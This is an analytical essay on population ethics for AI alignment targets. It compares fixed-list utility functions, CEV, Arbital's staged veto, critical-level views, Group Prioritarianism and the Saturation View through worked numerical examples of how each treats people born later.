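| 8 billion | 10% | 50% | one ninth |
| 1 trillion | 10% | 99.2% | about 1/1,100 |

At roughly 130 million births a year, the number of later people would pass 890 million within seven years of the reference time. After that, each later person would count for less than a member of the fixed list.

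At these weights, the agent will accept any loss in later people's average wellbeing smaller than nine times the gain in the members' average. Suppose a policy raises the members' average from 0.80 to 0.85 and lowers later people's from 0.80 to 0.40. The members' gain adds 0.045 to the score and the later people's loss subtracts 0.04, so the agent adopts the policy. If there are a trillion later people, their total loss is a thousand times the members' total gain.

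Under the plain average, later people's share is the average of the shares that individual members give them, so the members need not all care about them equally. If a tenth of the members cared only about later people and the rest cared only about themselves, later people's share would still be 10%.

The creation incentive returned in the earlier example where members cared about everyone else's total wellbeing. Caring about the average instead limits this incentive but does not remove it. If F is 0.6, the agent can raise it to nearly 1.0 by creating enough easily satisfied people. This adds nearly 0.04 to the score, enough to offset a fall of up to 0.044 in the members' own average. Members who toured such a future might rate it low because they saw little value in engineered contentment, but a fixed formula like this one would not reflect their rating.

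Later people may also get much less than 10%. If concern halves with each generation, so that the first gets 5% and the second 2.5%, the tenth gets about 0.01%. And if members rate only their own experience, which is one way to read Hibbard's equations, later people matter only if they are part of a member's life. A grandchild who visits every week might do well, but someone born in 2300 would get nothing.

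### Weight is not the same as resources

Suppose the agent divides all resources between the members and later people, and each group's average wellbeing is the square root of its fraction. If the members get a fraction x, the score is

0.9√x + 0.1√(1 − x).

This is highest when x is 81/82. Later people then get only about 1.2% of the resources, despite having a tenth of the weight, and their average wellbeing is 0.11.

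People born later do far better if the members' needs are limited. If 1% of the resources is enough to bring every member to 1.0, the agent can improve the score further only by helping later people, so it gives them the other 99%. Even a very slight concern for them would be enough, because no other use of those resources would raise the score.

An AI powerful enough to reshape the world might create that kind of abundance. However, a commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style page about CEV, doubts that growth would end such conflicts. The commenter agrees that it would if people only wanted happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and satisfying any of these takes resources. For example, a member who wants distant galaxies left untouched would still compete with later people even if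 every personal need were met.

The balance shifts again as members die, because the agent can no longer change w_i once that member's life is over. After the last member dies, only F still varies between options, so the agent works entirely for later people. If the members also had wishes about the world itself, those wishes would still compete with F. The danger to later people is therefore greatest while members are alive, when the agent might use up resources or make irreversible commitments. With good enough medicine, that period could last a very long time.

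### Relying on the members' concern

Dai was not satisfied with indirect protection. After arriving at U″, which counts only the people alive at T0, Dai asked why those who happen to be alive at "some arbitrary point in time" should shape the whole future of the universe. Dai suspected few utilitarians would want that kind of utilitarianism.

Two readers thought it was the right outcome. One, wedrifid, pointed out that many people alive at that arbitrary moment have altruistic preferences, which could extend to future agents. The other, jimmy, wanted an AI that maximised only jimmy's own utility, so that other people would count only as much as jimmy cared about them.

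For the people on the list, this argument is hard to fault. Their utilities already include whatever concern they have for later people. If the agent gave later people extra weight, it would sometimes choose a future that scored lower by the members' ratings than the one it would otherwise choose, and never one that scored higher.

But that explains only why members would prefer the list, and later people have no reason to find it persuasive. Another reader, amcknight, made a similar point about wedrifid's principle that the universe should satisfy "my preferences". The principle sounds arbitrary if a name replaces "my", since amcknight could just as well demand a universe that satisfied amcknight. A fourth reader asked why a moral philosophy can't be arbitrary. jimmy's reason for serving more people than oneself was that cooperation makes the project more likely to succeed. That reason doesn't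 apply to people born later, who can neither help nor obstruct the project.

Nanani argued on practical grounds that an AI should give more weight to the preferences of people who are here now, because we can only guess what people who are not here want. This uncertainty is a reason to discount later people's preferences, but not to ignore the ones we can predict with confidence, such as not wanting to be tortured.

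wedrifid's other reason for accepting U″ was more modest. wedrifid considered utilitarianism naive, and liked U″ because it seemed coherent enough to implement without a catastrophic or absurd result. This defends the list as a safe instruction for an AI, and leaves open whether it treats later people fairly.

Dai replied that the post was mostly for utilitarians, and that Dai was not one but wanted to see the most coherent version of their view. Dai evidently still thinks the matter is unsettled. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists problems in AI risk that Dai has tried to make clear to other people, including problems with utilitarianism and CEV. Dai explained in the comments that the main purpose is to make it less likely that anyone builds or deploys very powerful AI while company leaders, officials and voters don't know about these problems.

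### Why CEV starts with the living

CEV also consults only people who exist when the AI starts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) expected trillions, quadrillions or even octillions of later lives, compared with the six billion people then alive. But he thought the six billion "carry the seed complexity", since later minds will develop out of theirs, and that they should make at least some of the key decisions. He wanted future generations to be able to rethink those decisions.

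One reason to start with a small group is that the group can enlarge itself. CEV's first task is to work out what should replace it, so the people it consults could decide to include others. Yudkowsky suggests that a majority might admit chimpanzees in the next round. Arbital applies the same reasoning to mammals in general. If nearly everyone would conclude on reflection that mammals should have a say, CEV will include them. Including them from the start would make a mistake permanent if people would not reach that conclusion.

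Including someone by mistake is hard to undo because they then get a say in every later decision, including whether they stay. Arbital describes a scenario in which the extrapolated wishes of animals outvote those of humans, and the animals choose a world where they are raised to "God-Emperors" and rule over other, suffering animals. Yudkowsky draws a general rule from cases where a design is easier to adopt than to abandon, which is that the initial design should not take steps that later rounds cannot reverse.

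Arbital acknowledges that both reasons would also support consulting only the people who contributed to the project, because their extrapolated wishes will include the rest of humanity if that is right. Its reason for including everyone alive is political. Living people can protest, withdraw their support or fight for control of the AI, and "everyone alive" is a simple group that they might all accept without bargaining. The dead can't do any of this, so this reason doesn't extend to people like the physicist Leo Szilard, though it would be nice to consult him.

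These reasons are weaker for a fixed list than for CEV, because a fixed list has no later round in which to admit anyone. Its members can still rate highly a future in which the agent hands over to another agent that counts newcomers, but they will do so only if they want newcomers to count, and not merely to live well. Mistaken exclusions also matter, not just mistaken inclusions, because people wrongly left off the list cannot vote themselves in, and whatever the agent does to them in the meantime may be irreversible.

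The political reason does not fully explain whom CEV includes either. CEV consults young children, tribes who have never heard of AI and any frozen people whom doctors could revive, though none of them can protest. One of the reasons Arbital gives for including them is that they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. A baby born a week after the reference time will be present too, probably for longer than most of the people on the list. The creation incentive is a better reason for leaving that baby out, since the agent can influence who is born once it has started.

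The commenter on the same page denies that the living are an especially natural group, and imagines five people who each propose a different one:

- Alice would give equal weight to every living person.
- Bob would include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all humans who have ever lived.
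- Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations.

None of these stands out clearly enough to rule out the others. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the commenter says, the obvious approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to fight. Equal weights would not do this, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter's alternative is no better for people born later. They cannot fight anyone, so it would give them no influence.

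### Living under old values

People on the list may harm later people even if they care a great deal about them, because they judge what is good for later people by their own values. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He expects people's values to change as they become richer, more intelligent and better educated, so he would have the agent redefine its utility function periodically.

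Yudkowsky imagines how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad to see slavery gone. But most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

A fixed list from 1800 with value anchoring would give such reactions lasting force. An abolitionist on the list might have cared deeply about his great-grandchildren and, for that reason, given a low rating to a future in which they married whom they liked. Suppose later people would rate their own lives at 0.9 in a free society and 0.4 in a traditional one, while the members rate those lives at 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. If nothing else differs and the members give later people 10% of the weight, the traditional society scores 0.04 higher, so the agent brings it about. The more the members cared about later people,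 the larger this advantage would be.

Members can avoid this if they want later people to get whatever those people want. The agent would then pay attention to later people's values. But it can also influence those values, so it could do what the members asked by making later people want very little. To prevent this, the members would have to object to it more strongly than they wish to see later people satisfied.

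CEV deals with old values by extrapolating them. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks would have told an AI to arrange glorious deaths in battle. An AI following CEV would instead have acted on what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky writes that if we would predictably object strongly to the rules later, the rules change now.

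This helps to the extent that later generations disagree with us because they know more or have thought further. If they disagree because they grew up in different circumstances or altered their own minds, even full information might not lead us to their view. Hibbard's simulated members see what a future looks like before they rate it, but his equations use the opinions they hold at that point rather than those they would hold after years of argument and reflection.

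Later values are not always better, either. Arbital warns against having an AI predict what people will think in a thousand years and then act on that prediction. The AI would influence what they think, and without an AI, people might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. List members who had formed their values before such an accident could help prevent it. But a list that protects later generations from their mistakes will also hold back changes they would be right to make.

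### A majority that does not care

The danger is greatest for people whom the members would want to mistreat. Yudkowsky considered a version of this in 2004, in which perhaps only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% would pass a rule letting anybody with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The 80% would lose nothing under this rule. He called this a real possibility.

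In what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of people want rights for themselves but would be content to create artificial people and hurt them. By assumption, they would still want this after any reasonable extrapolation, so more knowledge would not change their minds. The artificial people have no say because they do not exist when the AI consults everyone.

The other 10% might be able to prevent it. Hibbard's design relies on the concave function to protect minorities. Suppose every member rates the best future without slavery at 0.8, and the minority rate a future with slavery at 0. With a plain average, slavery wins if the majority rate it above 0.89. With the square root as the concave function, they have to rate it above 0.99. But this protection weakens quickly if the minority object less strongly. If they rate slavery at 0.2 instead of 0, the square-root threshold falls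 to 0.89.

CEV also considers how strong and clear preferences are, not only how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. According to Arbital, a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to protect them, because most people would gain little from hurting them. The selfish majority in the example is harder to stop because its members would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that their preference outweighs even a strong objection.

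Giving more weight to strong preferences can also help cruel minorities. In a 2023 addition to the page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out a flaw in one such scheme, where delegates for each person bargain over the future and, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99% would then hand over all their resources to avoid a 1% chance of hell.

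### The staged check

Arbital suggests a safeguard against the selfish majority. It gives the project's contributors a veto without letting them design the outcome:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want. It ignores any worries they would have about the later steps, so that the veto does not influence the result.
2. It works out what the contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them accept or reject the first result. They cannot amend it. They judge only whether it is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better by refusing.
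3. If they accept, the AI carries out the result.
4. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone alive. This time it discards the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on the new result under the same conditions. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely.

Anyone who objects to the fourth step has to explain why others should not be allowed to act unilaterally against people who would act unilaterally themselves. Arbital describes this as "poetic justice".

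The check can protect artificial people only through a smaller group of existing people. The example assumes the contributors are kinder than the majority. If they are equally indifferent, they will accept the first result and the later steps will never happen. Contributors to an AI project could easily share a blind spot about artificial people, particularly if they expected to profit from owning them.

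The fourth step also depends on who counts as "other people". Someone might respect the wishes of every living human, even with unchecked power, and still be happy to own artificial slaves. If the filter covers only the treatment of living humans, this person passes, and the second result may be as bad as the first. The contributors' second vote would then be the last safeguard.

A vote on whether something is too horrible will not prevent ordinary neglect, because the contributors might well accept later people leading dull, cramped lives when they could have had excellent ones. A stricter test would bring back the problem of old values. Yudkowsky discussed a similar safeguard called the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no. He was sure that something about the future would horrify us however well things went, as people in 1800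 would have been horrified by much about the year 2000. A judge who is quick to reject cruelty may also reject things that later people would rightly value.

*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives another reason to doubt the members' kindness. One risk it lists is that people who gain power over space colonies or vast virtual environments through AI will become corrupt, or will reveal "a dismaying true nature". Value anchoring helps against corruption, since the agent uses the values people had before they gained the power, but not if the power only reveals what they wanted all along.

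### Who represents people born later

In chapter 10 of his book, Hibbard discusses another group of people with no direct weight. His AI has to observe people closely to learn their values, so he suggests letting them opt out. Those who opt out completely do not appear in the utility function, and their only protection is "compassion in the values of other humans". People born after the date of a fixed list are in the same position, except that they did not choose it.

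His chapter gives some reason to worry about how far compassion extends. He cites work by Susan Fiske and Eric Dépret, who found that powerful people make less effort to learn about others and rely more on stereotypes. Members of a fixed list would have enormous power over everyone born later. But he also notes that some corporations treat distant communities in ways that would horrify their stockholders, who rarely see those communities, if the same things happened in their own lives. This suggests people are often ignorant of the harm rather than indifferent to it. The simulated tours could help with this if members looked in the right places.

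Hibbard also discusses private AI systems that serve only their owners. To protect everyone else, he suggests forbidding any action that would lower any person's rating of the future too far. A designer could add this rule to a fixed list to protect living people who had opted out, but it is hard to apply to people born later. They have no rating at the reference time for the agent to lower, and if its actions determine who is born, there may be no outcome in which the same people would have been better off. The designer would need a minimum standard that applied to everyone, regardless of who was born.

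According to the preface, the chapter argues that developers of advanced AI "represent the interests of all future humans", while the chapter itself refers to "all of humanity". Hibbard compares AI designers and the people who control their resources to elected officials and company directors, who make decisions for others and may be tempted to serve themselves. He wants law and public opinion to recognise that AI designers represent others, and he wants the public to have access to the designers' work.

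Openness can restrain officials and directors because the people they represent can find out what they do and object. Someone born in 2100 could read how the designers of 2045 drew up their list, but by then the agent would have been following it for 55 years. If the designers take on the duty to represent future humans, they have to carry it out before they switch the agent on, for instance by building in the updates that Hibbard recommends or setting a minimum standard for later lives.

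## Counting everyone who will or could live

A designer who wants people born later to count directly could omit the reference time. Dai's function U does this, but it rewards an agent for creating easily satisfied people. Other rules without a reference time define the counted set differently or change how much each extra person adds to the score, and some of them might avoid this problem.

### A utility function for every object

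The widest counted set anyone has written down includes every physical object. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, begins by objecting that the usual formulas assume a list of agents and their utility functions, which the physical world doesn't provide. The world contains matter that follows laws, and someone must specify which parts of it have preferences and what they prefer.

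He works with cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule updates all the cells at every time step. A structure is any finite set of cells with their states at one step. It might be a pattern that behaves like an animal or a rock, or an arbitrary scatter of cells.

To find out what a structure s wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose it in order to maximise some utility function u, and asks how likely each u is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

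P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick s. P(u) is the starting plausibility of u, which is higher for functions with short descriptions. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u) × P(u) over all candidate functions.

Suppose a device keeps a lamp lit, and it either wants the lamp lit (starting plausibility 0.2) or doesn't care about anything (0.8). Someone who wanted the lamp lit would pick this device with probability 0.1, and someone who didn't care would pick it with probability 0.001. The probability that the device wants the lamp lit is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0008), or about 0.96.

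The formula avoids assigning some implausible goals to structures. Entropy, or disorder, increases almost everywhere, so a structure that increases it does so no better than countless others, and P(s | u) is low for the goal of increasing entropy. A goal tailored to whatever a structure happens to do needs a long description, so its P(u) is low.

A structure's welfare in history h is the average of u(h) over all the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's score is then

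the sum over all time steps, all structures at each step and all functions u of P(u | s) × u(h).

This sum counts one brain many times, because the brain minus one of its cells is another structure. A life that lasts twice as long also covers twice as many steps.

Oesterheld expects rocks and random scatters to get high probabilities only for constant functions. Because these functions give every history the same value, they don't affect decisions unless the agent can turn a rock or scatter into something else. Every set of cells holds some structure at every step, so the agent can change what the structures are but not increase their number. If a heap of rubble gives every history the value c, and the agent rebuilds it as a being that gives the resulting history the value v, the score rises by v − c for each step the being lasts. The agent therefore still has an incentive to create any being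 with v above c.

The ideal being to create may not resemble a person. The lamp device has a simple goal that it achieves perfectly, and it takes far fewer resources to build than a contented human. Oesterheld warns that "some kind of trivial agents with trivial preferences" might dominate the comparison between histories. He could not check this because nobody can compute a sum over all structures and all functions, and the total may be infinite or depend on the order of addition. He presents the formula as a first step that later work might revise or discard. His worry looks well founded for an agent that can rearrange matter, because the formula amounts to U with no limit on what counts as a person.

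### A deal with possible people

Dai saw more promise in an approach by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats morality as a kind of deal among people with different preferences. The parties include past and future people, as well as people who could exist but never will.

Counting every possible person would completely remove the incentive to create easily satisfied people. Possible people are parties to the deal whether or not the agent creates them, so creating them adds nobody to the count. But Dai thought Hanson had not worked out the details, and asked whether an AI should add up every logically possible utility function with equal weight.

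A reader answered that the result would be nothing at all. For every utility function u there is an opposite one, which on a 0-to-1 scale is 1 − u. Together they give history h

u(h) + (1 − u(h)) = 1.

Each such pair adds 1 to every history, so all histories tie. Dai agreed, and explained that the question was rhetorical and meant to show that the proposal was incomplete.

Unequal weights would break the tie. If u has weight a and its opposite has weight b, the pair contributes b + (a − b) × u(h), so only the difference between the weights matters. Favouring functions with short descriptions, as Oesterheld does, would make little difference, because reversing a function adds only a few symbols to its description. To get a useful answer, the designer would have to decide which goals deserve more weight than their opposites, which is most of what the deal was supposed to settle.

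Another reader, apparently Hanson himself, replied that the cancellation makes the method "impotent" but not wrong. The agent could break the tie by creating the creatures that existing ones would like to exist, and would then try to satisfy the new creatures' preferences too.

This reply makes the rule work much like the fixed list. Existing creatures are also possible creatures, so the equal-weight sum already includes them and their opposites. They can break the tie only if they get extra weight for existing. Merely possible people then have no influence on any decision, and the agent creates ten satisfied newcomers only if the people already alive want them, as it would with a fixed list.

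Under the second half of the reply, newcomers count once they exist, unlike under a fixed list. That makes it a moving-date rule, so an agent following it would have the usual reason to fix its list before anyone new arrived. Without the second half, the reply amounts to a fixed list plus an enormous number of possible people whose utilities cancel out.

It is also hard to call this a deal, because people who will never exist have nothing to trade. In the same discussion, jimmy remarked that living people are the easiest to trade with, but that it is possible to trade with the dead. For instance, someone may leave money on the understanding that others will respect their wishes. The reason to include people who will never exist would have to be fairness, which would then have to determine the weights.

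### Critical levels

A designer could instead count only actual people and reduce what each newcomer adds. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount c, the critical level, for everyone who exists. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write the resulting score as

V = the sum of (w_i − c) = total wellbeing − c × the number of people,

where w_i is person i's wellbeing. A newcomer raises the score only if their wellbeing is above c. Part of the appeal is that a positive c avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a life barely worth living then lowers the score.

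In the running example, option A serves two existing people, who score 0.9 and 0.8. Option B neglects them, so that each scores 0.2, and creates ten others at 1.0. With c at 0.9, A scores −0.1 and B scores −0.4, so the agent chooses A. However, every further newcomer at 1.0 adds 0.1, and with fourteen of them B overtakes A. In general, B wins when the number of newcomers k satisfies

k > 1.3 / (1 − c),

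because 1.3 is what the existing people lose. If c is 0.99, the agent needs more than 130 newcomers, which would hardly trouble an agent that can copy software.

Only a critical level of 1, the top of the scale, removes the incentive to create easily satisfied people. The score then matches Peter Singer's moral ledger, which gives the agent a reason to end humanity. Slightly lower levels have a milder version of this fault. At 0.9, a child who will live at 0.6 counts as a loss of 0.3. Hong (2024) points out in *Group prioritarianism* that people who hold this view should accept replacing humans with happier digital minds, unless they set the level far above even those minds' welfare, in which case they should favour extinction.

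In Oesterheld's formula, the constant value of the rubble works as a critical level too, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

### Counting groups

Hong's own proposal starts from minds he calls supers, which turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten supers, each with 100 times as much wellbeing. The total view, the average view and prioritarianism all imply that we should replace the human with the supers, and keep making such replacements until no humans are left.

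To resist this, Hong gives weight to how well groups are doing, as well as individuals. One of his examples is a choice between saving the last hundred polar bears and building a shopping centre on their habitat, which would benefit a thousand humans. Many people would save the bears even if the shopping centre produced more wellbeing. With one group of humans and one of supers, his Group Prioritarianism scores a population as

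O = g(total wellbeing of humans) + g(total wellbeing of supers),

where g is a concave function such as the square root, applied to each group instead of each person.

If the ten newcomers are supers, option A scores √1.7 = 1.30 and option B scores √0.4 + √10 = 3.79. Option C, which removes the two humans and creates the same ten newcomers, scores √10 = 3.16. C is further behind B than it was under the plain sum. To put C ahead, the humans' resources would now have to support five extra newcomers instead of one.

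But B beats A by a wide margin, and would still beat it with only one newcomer, whereas the plain sum required two. The first member of a new group adds more than anyone else could, because g is steepest near zero. The formula, used on its own, therefore strengthens the incentive to create a new kind of being.

Hong sees a version of this problem. Suppose a single group has a total wellbeing of 1,000, and society splits it into two equal groups by slightly mistreating bald people. With the square root, the score rises from about 31.6 to almost 44.7. He finds this absurd and adds a principle that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so nobody can improve the world just by forming a group. A and B also become incomparable, which leaves no reason either to create the supers or to avoid creating them. An agent that chooses by comparing scores would need another rule to decide.

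Once the supers exist, the formula determines how to share resources with them. If they are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, humans get about 0.1% of everything under the square root and about half under a logarithm. The result also depends on how the designer defines groups. If each person is a separate group, the formula becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it ranks populations by their total wellbeing. Hong leaves the definition open, but suggests that the groups should help explain large differences in wellbeing. He doubts that anyone could put each new super into a group of its own, since society would have to treat every one of them differently. That doubt is reasonable for human societies, but an agent that designs minds from scratch might be able to do so easily.

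### Discounting near-duplicates

Most theories of population ethics imply that the best use of resources is to find the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit and copy it endlessly. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from a research organisation, proposes a theory that avoids this result. It places every possible kind of experience or life on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Leaving out suffering, and with a sum in place of the draft's integral, the score is

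V = the sum over all kinds s of C(s) × φ(I(s)).

I(s) is the total wellbeing of everyone of kind s, plus a contribution from people of similar kinds. The function φ is concave and never rises above 1, so C(s) is the most that kind s can contribute. Forethought's simplified version uses φ(x) = x / (x + 1).

We can apply this to the three options by setting every C(s) to 1 and ignoring contributions from similar kinds. The two existing people are of different kinds, and the newcomers are either all identical or all different.

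| Newcomers | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| Ten different people | 0.92 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Copies can never add more than 1 in total, so they cannot make up for harm to a large and varied population. If the utility of each of a hundred existing people, all different, fell from 0.85 to 0.2, the score would drop by 29.3, and no number of copies could restore it. Adding 59 satisfied people of different kinds would restore it, while restoring the plain sum would take 66. The agent therefore still gains by creating people, as long as it makes them different from one another.

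In *The Saturation View*, his reply to readers of the draft, MacAskill explains that trivial variations, such as changing the colour of an object in the background of an experience, do not escape the discount. The ceiling on each kind also matters. A reader of Forethought's summary asked why φ should have one, when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, enough copies could outweigh any loss.

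The discount can also endanger existing people who resemble one another. Suppose a hundred people of the same kind are each at 0.85. Together they score 85/86, or 0.988. If the agent lets them all fall to 0.2, they still score 0.952, so creating one person of a new kind at just 0.04 would more than offset the loss. The agent could even raise the total score by removing all hundred and creating two perfectly satisfied people of two new kinds. Another reader of the summary objected that one person's first taste of a sweet could outweigh lives of bliss for any number of people, if others had already had enough bliss of that sort.

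Forethought's preferred version softens these results by keeping φ almost linear until the number of near-duplicates is enormous, perhaps in the trillions or far beyond. MacAskill writes that two blissful copies are much better than one. He also leans towards applying the formula to single experiences instead of whole lives, partly because the agent would otherwise favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. But if φ is almost linear, ten copies count almost in full, and B is again far ahead of A. The discount would restrain only an agent that had already created a vast number of similar minds.

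Suffering is also a problem for the view, whether or not it saturates in the same way as wellbeing. If it does, then once there is enough suffering of one kind, more of it barely lowers the total value, so the view gives an agent that has already created many miserable workers little reason not to create more. If suffering instead adds up without limit, a tiny chance of enough mild suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia. Forethought regards the view's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

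### Steering an agent with bland lives

Under the total view or a critical-level view, what a newcomer adds to the score doesn't depend on who else exists. Tarsney and Thomas call such views separable, meaning that adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes which is better. The average view, Group Prioritarianism and the Saturation View are not separable, so outsiders can influence an agent that follows one of these views by changing who else exists.

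Suppose everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view, and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The two galaxies can exchange messages but cannot otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans want the Milky Way to maximise its total wellbeing, so they breed quintillions of small, short-lived animals whose experiences are so bland that their wellbeing is close to zero, and send proof of this. The people of the Milky Way now have to include these animals in the average. As a result, they act almost exactly as the total view recommends while still accepting the average view.

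The running example shows how this happens. In the version used here, neglecting the two existing people frees resources for only two newcomers, so the average view favours serving the existing people and the total view favours neglecting them. The next table adds bland lives at zero, which here means a neutral life.

| Bland lives elsewhere | Average if the agent serves the two existing people | Average if it neglects them and creates two others |
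|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.142 | 0.171 |

Three bland lives are enough to reverse the choice. With eight billion existing people and eight billion newcomers, the Andromedans would need to number about 11.4 billion to reverse it.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a general result behind this. If N people with average wellbeing c exist whatever the agent does, adding n people with average wellbeing x changes the overall average by

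n(x − c) / (n + N).

When N is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the agent in effect ranks its options by n(x − c). This is the critical-level score, with c set by the background population, so whoever controls that population controls c. If outsiders set c near zero, the agent follows the total view. If they created enough people at 0.95, the agent would treat adding a child at 0.6 as a loss. If they created enough miserable people, it would treat adding people who are slightly less miserable as an improvement.

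The Andromedans' plan could take few resources, since creating a life probably takes more the further its wellbeing is from zero, and the resources needed may rise faster than the wellbeing does. Forged evidence would take even fewer resources if it convinced the agent. Those in the Milky Way cannot use the same tactic in return, because the Andromedans' view is separable and nothing created in the Milky Way will change their choices. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) add that the average view can defeat itself in this way. The existence of people who hold it gives others a reason to create bland lives, which lower the average if it was already positive.

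Outsiders could manipulate the other two rules by creating people who resemble those the agent serves. Under Group Prioritarianism with the square root, raising the total wellbeing of option A's two humans by 1 would add 0.34 to the score. If outsiders created a hundred happy humans elsewhere, the same benefit would add only 0.05. Hong accepts that distant people can matter in this way. He thinks whether an Egyptian or a non-Egyptian should get a chocolate bar may depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and he welcomes this because it leaves room for reparations. Under the Saturation View, outsiders could fill up the kinds of life that humans lead, but they would need an astronomical number of similar lives if φ is almost straight, and each life affects only a tiny part of the landscape.

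A fixed list prevents this kind of manipulation once the reference time has passed, unless the members care about the lives that outsiders create.

Tarsney and Thomas do not think the manipulation is a strong reason to reject the average view, since almost every agent can be exploited in some way. It may also have little effect in practice, because the background population is already very large. Their most conservative estimate, which counts only past mammals and gives less weight to those with short lives or few neurons in the cortex, is equivalent to more than ten trillion individuals. A few billion more bland lives would hardly change an average over that many. But if those mammals' lives were close to neutral on average, an agent that included them would already neglect the two existing people and create the two newcomers, even without the manipulation.
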